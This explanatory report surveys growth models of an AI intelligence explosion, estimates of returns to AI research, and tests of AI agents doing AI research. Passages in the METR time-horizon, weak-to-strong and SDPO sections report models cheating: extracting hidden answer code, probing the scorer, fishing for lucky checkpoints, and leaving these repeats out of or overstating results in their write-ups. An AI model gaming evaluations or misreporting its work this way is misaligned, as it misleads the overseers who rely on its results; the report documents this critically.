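He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. By measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time, researchers could see when extra agents mostly duplicate work and whether better coordination tools delay that point. It would be hard to distinguish diminishing returns caused by wasted effort from those caused by a larger group using up the easy ideas sooner and having to work on harder ones.

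### What the models measure

Most growth models increase the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence, and Ord regards a model of rising intelligence as an important missing piece. Such a model is difficult to build partly because, as Chalmers noticed, the shape of progress depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. However, switching from a score to its logarithm does not remove a singularity, because if the score passes every finite level by some date, its logarithm does too.

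Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. A system that makes one mistake in every ten tasks succeeds 90% of the time, and one that makes a mistake in every thousand succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the average number of tasks per mistake became infinite, the success rate would only rise to 100%. Ord sees a similar problem with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still be bad at learning new skills.

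Even infinite efficiency could leave a system weak at work whose results a computer cannot check.

Some researchers have started to model the quality of AI researchers as well as their number. *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems' research taste, meaning how good they are at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI takeoff, includes a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of the speed-up from AI come faster than the last. Using *TasteVal*'s estimate of how quickly taste improves raises the share of simulations with this result from 51% to 88%. The estimate depends on assumptions about parts of taste that *TasteVal* does not measure. Faster doublings also do not guarantee a singularity in Ord's sense. If every cycle takes a month and the gains keep growing, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but capability is still finite at every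 date.

### Which limits would prevent an explosion

A handicap that is equally large at every stage slows an explosion but does not stop progress from accelerating. Forethought uses this argument in a 2026 article about shortages of training data. Today's AI systems learn about standard methods from millions of human-written pages, and there would be no such pages about methods that AI had just invented. If this made every step take 50% longer, doublings of 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months would become doublings of 18, 15.7 and 13.6 months, each still shorter than the last. The argument fails if the handicap grows. In this example, progress would stop accelerating if the slowdown factor started at 1.5 and rose by 15% with each step.

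A ceiling on efficiency would end an intelligence explosion but might not prevent one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the possible efficiency gains after AI takes over AI research at between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold. If efficiency doubled every month, it would reach the lower figure in about 20 months and the higher one in about four and a half years. The lowest possible ceiling matters most, and Ord notes that progress could stall well short of any physical limit because of weaknesses in the AI system that started it.

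A minimum cycle length rules out a mathematical singularity, but years of progress could still arrive within months unless the cycle is long or the gains from each one are small. In Trammell's third case, acceleration can't sustain itself, though a large enough one-time speed-up would still be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

The most serious threat to a software intelligence explosion is a limit that pushes *r* below one. Some better algorithms, for instance, help only in models trained with more computing power, which would not be available if the stock of chips were fixed. Forethought considers the possibility that algorithms would improve only half as fast as a result. An *r* of 1.5 would then fall to 0.75, and each doubling would take longer than the one before.

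## What historical data say about returns to AI research

In the basic growth model, growth speeds up if *r* is near 1.5 and slows down if it is near 0.75, and published estimates cover both values. Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew, mostly using data from years when people did nearly all AI research.

### How to estimate r

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year (about 1.6 doublings) while research effort grows 2.3-fold (about 1.2 doublings), *r* is 1.6 divided by 1.2, or about 1.3.

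Cunningham and colleagues show that this ratio equals λ/β if efficiency grows at a steady rate. The help from extra researchers then exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the ratio measures the relative strength of the two effects. The estimate can be badly wrong after a sudden change in how fast the workforce grows. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so that *r* is 1.5, and the workforce has long doubled every four years. If it suddenly starts to double every year, efficiency takes years to reach its new growth rate, and the first year's data would give a ratio of about 0.4. This is a practical concern because staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown very quickly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

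The ratio should also count all the research effort that contributed to the gains, including work done elsewhere. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained system, but most of the data are about the cost of training one. Using the past ratio to predict an intelligence explosion also assumes that AI researchers will contribute in the same way as the people and chips that produced the earlier gains.

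A common comparison is with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the finding that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors requires more and more research effort. Even so, *r* can be well above one.

Research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors per chip doubled about twenty times, so *r* for chips was almost 5. Davidson's earlier estimates were about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Forethought warns that both may be somewhat high. In most fields, returns have diminished faster than in software.

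### How fast algorithms have improved

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table converts the main ones into yearly rates.

| What researchers measured | Period | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Computation to train an image classifier (Epoch AI) | 2012–2022 | 2.5 times | 1.4–8.0 |
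| Computation to train an image classifier (OpenAI) | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | – |
| Computation to run an open model at a fixed score on graduate science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |
| All algorithmic progress, including improvements made after the main training run | Recent years | 3.6 times | 2.0–37 |

Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all algorithmic progress. The estimate for running a model is closest to the quantity the theory uses, but it covers a small number of models over about a year and a half, and its makers inferred it from prices.

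A yearly rate also doesn't show whether researchers or bigger computers produced the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

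The missing gains seem to come from changes that help more as training runs get larger. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating these trends to the computing power of 2023, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. All other changes together contributed a gain of about 2.6-fold over the whole period.

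If a new design's advantage doubles whenever training runs become ten times larger, its measured gain would grow by about 53% a year even without further inventions, because computation for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. An estimate of *r* would include that growth as a return to research, but the growth would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as progress of about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort grew 2.3-fold a year, the first figure gives an *r* of 1.1 and the second 0.5.

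The experiments are good evidence that scale matters, but much weaker evidence about how much it matters. The largest model had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the models tested. The reconstruction accounts for less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain, and it leaves out gains from better training data because Gundlach and colleagues found the published estimates too uncertain. A software explosion would also begin with a huge stock of chips, so AI researchers could still look for designs that work well at that scale. They would lose only the extra gains from increasing the scale further.

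### Estimates of r

Several groups have compared progress in a field with the growth in research effort, which they often measure by counting published papers or their authors. Eth and Davidson collected the older estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. Tadepalli reports Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's more recent estimates for vision and language.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
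| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Computer vision, Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning from trial and error | 1.6 | – |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | – |

Eth and Davidson thought these figures might be too low for AI as a whole, because they mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training, such as better prompts. Each omission might double *r*, so their best guess was between 1 and 4. Because the supply of chips was also growing throughout these years, they lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where that supply stopped growing.

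Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central values, 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields, as evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but add that the data are limited and the models simplified. Ho and Whitfill themselves put little trust in the values. Counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, transformers use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. Counting the staff and chips of AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*. They had only an average growth rate for output, with no data on how progress varied from year to year. They also doubt that an equation designed for economies whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year will still hold when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold.

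Changing only the measure of research effort can move *r* across the threshold. The table below applies two rates of algorithmic progress to three measures of effort that Tadepalli reports.

| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | *r* if algorithms improve threefold a year | *r* if they improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.2 times | 5.3 | 11 |
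| Staff at OpenAI | 2.3 times | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Staff and experimental chips, weighted by spending | 3.2 times | 0.96 | 2.0 |

Ho and Whitfill's most damaging objection is that AI research also needs chips for experiments. Computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If researchers and chips contribute in proportion to what companies spend on them, automating the researchers multiplies only a third of the research input. Every estimate of *r* must then be divided by three, which lowers the estimate for language models from 1.9 to 0.6 and puts all their estimates below one.

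### Can researchers replace experiments?

Dividing by three assumes a middle case between two extremes. At one extreme, good researchers can make up for a lack of chips by designing better and smaller experiments. At the other, they achieve nothing extra without more chips.

Economists describe this range with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Here it is the percentage by which companies raise their computing power per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. Suppose researchers and chips start out equally important, and the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. Total research effort rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58, 32-fold if it is 1, twofold if it is 0.5, and not at all if it is zero.

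In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover staff, wages, computing power and the price of renting chips. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and chips look like good substitutes.

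Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ, replacing computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They calculated this number by dividing the company's research computing by the computing it uses for training. They made the change because improving the best models may require experiments at close to those models' scale, which keeps rising. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without more experiments.

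The two answers differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If a unit of computing halves in price but a frontier experiment needs ten times as many units, the experiment costs five times as much. In the first version, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing while it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace workers. In the second, the price of experiments rose faster than wages and companies still spent a growing share on them, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

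The data are too poor to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10%. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the results, but if the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. The second result depends especially on the ratio staying constant, because the assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same level every year.

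Each version also has a problem. Adding training compute to the calculation changed σ completely, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. The second, taken literally, implies that effective research effort hardly grew in a decade when algorithms improved steadily. The truth is probably between the two, since researchers can learn a good deal from small experiments but have to test some ideas at full scale. Even then, *r* could be above or below one.

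### Three calibrations

Three groups have used figures like these in full models of AI progress. Their central values of *r* are close, but their conclusions sound quite different.

| | Forethought | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of automation | AI does all the research | People and AI share the research, as now | AI does a growing share |
| Question | How much progress fits into one year? | Does progress already sustain its own acceleration? | Would recent trends lead to self-sustaining acceleration? |
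| Central *r* | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.07 for efficiency |
| Chips for experiments | Fixed, and as important as labour | Counted in past research effort | Left out |
| Result | About a 60% chance of at least three years' progress | Needs a 15% research gain per unit of capability, and has about 9% | Yes in 49% of simulations |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought has the most dramatic result, largely because it starts with a large speed-up. In it, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Using surveys of AI researchers and simple models, they estimate that this would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power, so an eightfold speed-up would deliver four years of ordinary progress in one year, even without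 further acceleration. The value of *r* matters more for their other result, a chance of about 20% of at least ten years of progress in one year.

Their *r* of 1.2 is the end of a chain of adjustments to Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision:

1. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems.
2. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training.
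3. They lower it to 3, because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing.
4. They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick up the easy gains available at each new scale of hardware.
5. They lower it to 1.2, because some of the remaining easy ideas will be gone by 2030.

Without the first two steps, the chain would end at about 0.4. The doubling in the first step is based on estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The third step is just as open to dispute. Davidson and Houlden take off only a quarter for the missing chips, whereas Ho and Whitfill's argument from spending would take off two-thirds and bring the final figure to about 0.5. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by pointing out that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies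 have not been able to run more of those over time anyway. They sample *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes the values implied by most of these objections.

Cunningham and colleagues study current AI progress using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes *r* equal to one. To keep up that pace without more people or chips, each seven-point gain in capability would have to triple research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

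For comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so this is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in people's productivity raises total research by less, since research also needs chips. However, 9% is an average, and the benefit per point was probably rising over the period.

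The 15% threshold depends on *r*. If *r* were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, and the reported productivity gain would exceed it. The conclusion that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration is reasonable, but it depends as much on doubts about the survey as on the calculation.

Tadepalli's model has two conditions, one for efficiency and one for capability. He estimates efficiency growth from four sources, giving half the weight to the cost of running models. He divides the rest equally among three training estimates, two of training efficiency and one of the small part of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. The average is about 2.5-fold a year, slightly more than the growth in staff at leading companies, so the efficiency returns are 1.07. If he had left out the scale-independent estimate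 and split its weight between the other two training estimates, the returns would have been about 1.24.

Tadepalli estimated capability returns at 3.45, well above one, using METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of that growth to software. He used the time people took on METR's test tasks to calculate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. This calculation relies on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Nobody has measured how easily work on one research task can replace work on another, so he took that figure from models of the whole economy. When he allowed for a range of values, the median capability return fell to 2.01.

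In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency returns exceeded one 56% of the time, capability returns 85% of the time, and both only 49% of the time. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Accounting for the chips needed for experiments, which the model leaves out, could lower the share. The comparison between the two conditions is more robust, with efficiency the weaker one in 80% of the simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

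AI companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing how much computation their recent models needed. The role of chips is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps replacing some of the people with AI systems to save money. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

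## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Almost all the data behind the estimates of *r* come from years when people did the research. Researchers now test how much of that work AI systems can do by giving them tasks under controlled conditions and comparing their results with those of human experts.

Self-improvement depends on success at the tasks that limit progress, because they cap the overall speed-up however fast AI does everything else. These tasks probably include choosing questions, designing experiments and deciding when to give up on an idea. Most tests instead cover work with a clear score, such as making code run faster, because a program can grade it easily and consistently.

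### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. For each system they fitted a curve for the chance of success, which in its simplest form is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

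Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, a system with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The AI system may work much faster than a person.

*Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists the longest horizons up to early 2026. METR published newer results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested recent models on a set that included much longer tasks. The last row of the table comes from a news report on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

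| Date | AI system | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | About a working week |

According to Faisal, the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

The recent values are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR, where Cotra works, had few very long tasks at the time, and had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing people doing them.

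Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. R&D World reports that discarding the attempts with cheating gave a time horizon of 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures for the model robust.

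The growth rate is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 could be 5 or 28. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

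Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. The roughly ninefold increase in time horizon in 2025 was therefore a much bigger advance than the tenfold increase the year before.

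The tasks in METR's original set have answers that testers can check. Faisal writes that no model in the November update met the standard on work that depends on judgment.

### Whether AI speeds up human developers

Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems that do well on benchmarks can fail to make people more productive. The best-known evidence is a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

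The trial used models from early 2025, so its result is now mainly a warning against trusting people's impressions of their own productivity. Newer follow-up data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggested that AI was speeding developers up. The data were hard to interpret because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks they expected it to help with most.

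METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI system. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Growth models depend on figures like this for how much a better AI system speeds up the next round of research. But this figure comes from one task with a clear score, and it does not show how fast people would have been without AI.

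### Research problems with a clear score

In 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that 61 experts had tried in eight-hour sessions. When both had two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time and were slightly ahead at eight hours.

Newer models now work on problems where people have competed for records. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight chips. By April 2026, METR (2026) had counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents. The contest is relevant to larger systems because leading open models use methods from it. But an agent may have learned its ideas from published code or papers, and the public record omits failed attempts.

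Prime Intellect, an AI company, later ran a NanoGPT training test without internet access. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were far better than the other models at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, but every successful technique resembled something already in the literature. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 also set a record for training an image classifier quickly, while the other models mostly made shallow adjustments.

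PostTrainBench, from March 2026, covers a larger part of AI development. An agent gets a small language model that has been through only its main training run, and has a fixed time to improve the model's scores on question-answering tests. *AI R&D Automation* reports that the best agents, running on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions of the models tuned by human teams. The gap shows that, as of early 2026, an agent working alone could not quickly replace human teams at this stage of development, but it is not a fair measure of relative skill because the human teams had far more time.

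### AI agents that beat researchers on a safety problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published the most impressive result of this kind. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents an open problem in alignment, which is how to train a strong model when the only available supervisor is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

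(accuracy of the trained student − accuracy of the weak teacher) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct answers − accuracy of the weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a method that produces a student with 70% accuracy scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97 at a total cost of about $18,000.

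The agents worked a total of 800 hours. The two people worked a total of 112, assuming eight-hour days. They were adjusting known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The study therefore compares a large, cheap effort by AI with a small one by people, which is realistic for a company but provides little evidence about who is better per hour.

The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test data. Some retrained a model from many random starting points and kept whichever version happened to score highest. Others worked out the correct answers to individual questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks.

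The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming data to see whether they held up. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. The researchers also adapted a third method, which had scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system, but it improved the result by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The agents had clearly found better methods for the small models they worked with, but these methods had not yet been shown to help a commercial model.

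A follow-up study had a stronger comparison with human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and flattery, without damaging a model's general ability. The best agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

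The two studies got different results from human guidance. Wen and colleagues got much better results when they gave each agent a different broad direction, since agents without directions soon converged on the same few ideas. In the later study, starting agents from the human researchers' ideas did not improve results. The variety of the initial suggestions may matter more than their quality.

### Rediscovering a training method

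Epoch AI's test also had a clear score, but the results were much worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

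On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains the model had obtained improperly. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods in the material available to the model. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, contrary to the model's claim.

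Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out of its own. A company that used these models for research would need people to check every result, which would offset part of the time saved.

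By the time Epoch AI finished the work, newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the testers gave it the paper. The models had trouble making SDPO work even when they had the idea.

One published method is a narrow basis for conclusions about research in general. However, the earlier study *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) withheld the methods of five papers in the same way, and an agent using GPT-5 beat the existing methods in only one of 15 attempts.

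### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that could not be graded automatically. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had agents write their own papers answering them. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model for tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it has learned to expect. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions.

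Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate allowance for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own, but scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

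Both agents ran into trouble when their first ideas did not work. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, based largely on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, and did not change direction in the remaining hundred or so hours.

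The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. The two papers can't show whether AI reviewers have this ability, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have judged the papers just as accurately.

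The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders had also argued publicly that runaway self-improvement was unlikely to come soon, and they made many of the choices about how to run the test. To check whether the agent software had caused the mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The model made most of the same mistakes.

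### Why the results differ

A clear score helped the agents in the weak-to-strong study, but Epoch AI's task had one too. Fast feedback probably also mattered. Each training run in the weak-to-strong study took less than two hours, and agents could have their results scored as often as they wanted, so they could make progress through many small trials.

The human standard was also much easier to beat in the study by Wen and colleagues, who compared their agents with a week of human tuning that had closed less than a quarter of the gap. Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and Kirgis and colleagues chose questions on which researchers had spent months. Many human teams would fail to invent a competitive training method or write a good conference paper under the same limits. The studies by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues therefore show that agents can't yet do such work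 reliably, but they don't show how far agents are behind a typical researcher.

Money explains less of the difference. The weak-to-strong agents cost about $2,000 each, and both Opus 4.8 agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol spent all $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea. More computing power would not have fixed either problem. The choice of model may matter more. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Epoch AI's result for that model may understate what the company can do internally.

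In all three studies, people chose the problem. This makes the results easier to interpret because, as *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out, when an agent picks its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. But it also means the studies barely test how well agents choose what to study.

How much this gap matters depends on how far developers can get by improving measurable quantities. Algorithmic efficiency is one such quantity, and the basic growth model requires only that it keep rising. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's leaders, accept that agents could speed up this kind of work but don't expect it to cause broad self-improvement or explosive progress. Their experiment did not test that judgment, which is about AI development as a whole. Kirgis and colleagues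 acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

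## Measurements from inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the text produced by the company's coding agents into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Between January and August the agents' output grew in every phase, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of it. The small share suggests that people still did most of the open-ended work, but it is only a rough sign, because even an important decision about what to study takes few words to write down.

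### What the companies count

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published several measures of AI's contribution:

| Company | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | 2.5 times (late 2025) | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) |
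| Anthropic | Research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed without human help | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August 2026) | $2,400 (October 2026) |

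The share of code written by AI is the easiest of these measurements to misread, because it can approach 100% while people still decide what the code should do. It counts the lines that Anthropic accepted into its shared codebase. The 26% figure is closer to a measure of autonomy, though a person still directs the work at a high level.

OpenAI's October figures come from a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

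For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. This probably favours tasks that are easy to check. Researchers also tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, which creates a bias in the opposite direction because the success rate can rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

The best recent models succeed about half the time on METR test tasks that would take a person about a working week. At OpenAI, agents working alone failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two measures differ in several ways, but a gap this large suggests that ordinary research is much messier than the test tasks.

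In September OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system does not have to succeed reliably or without help to meet this definition. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

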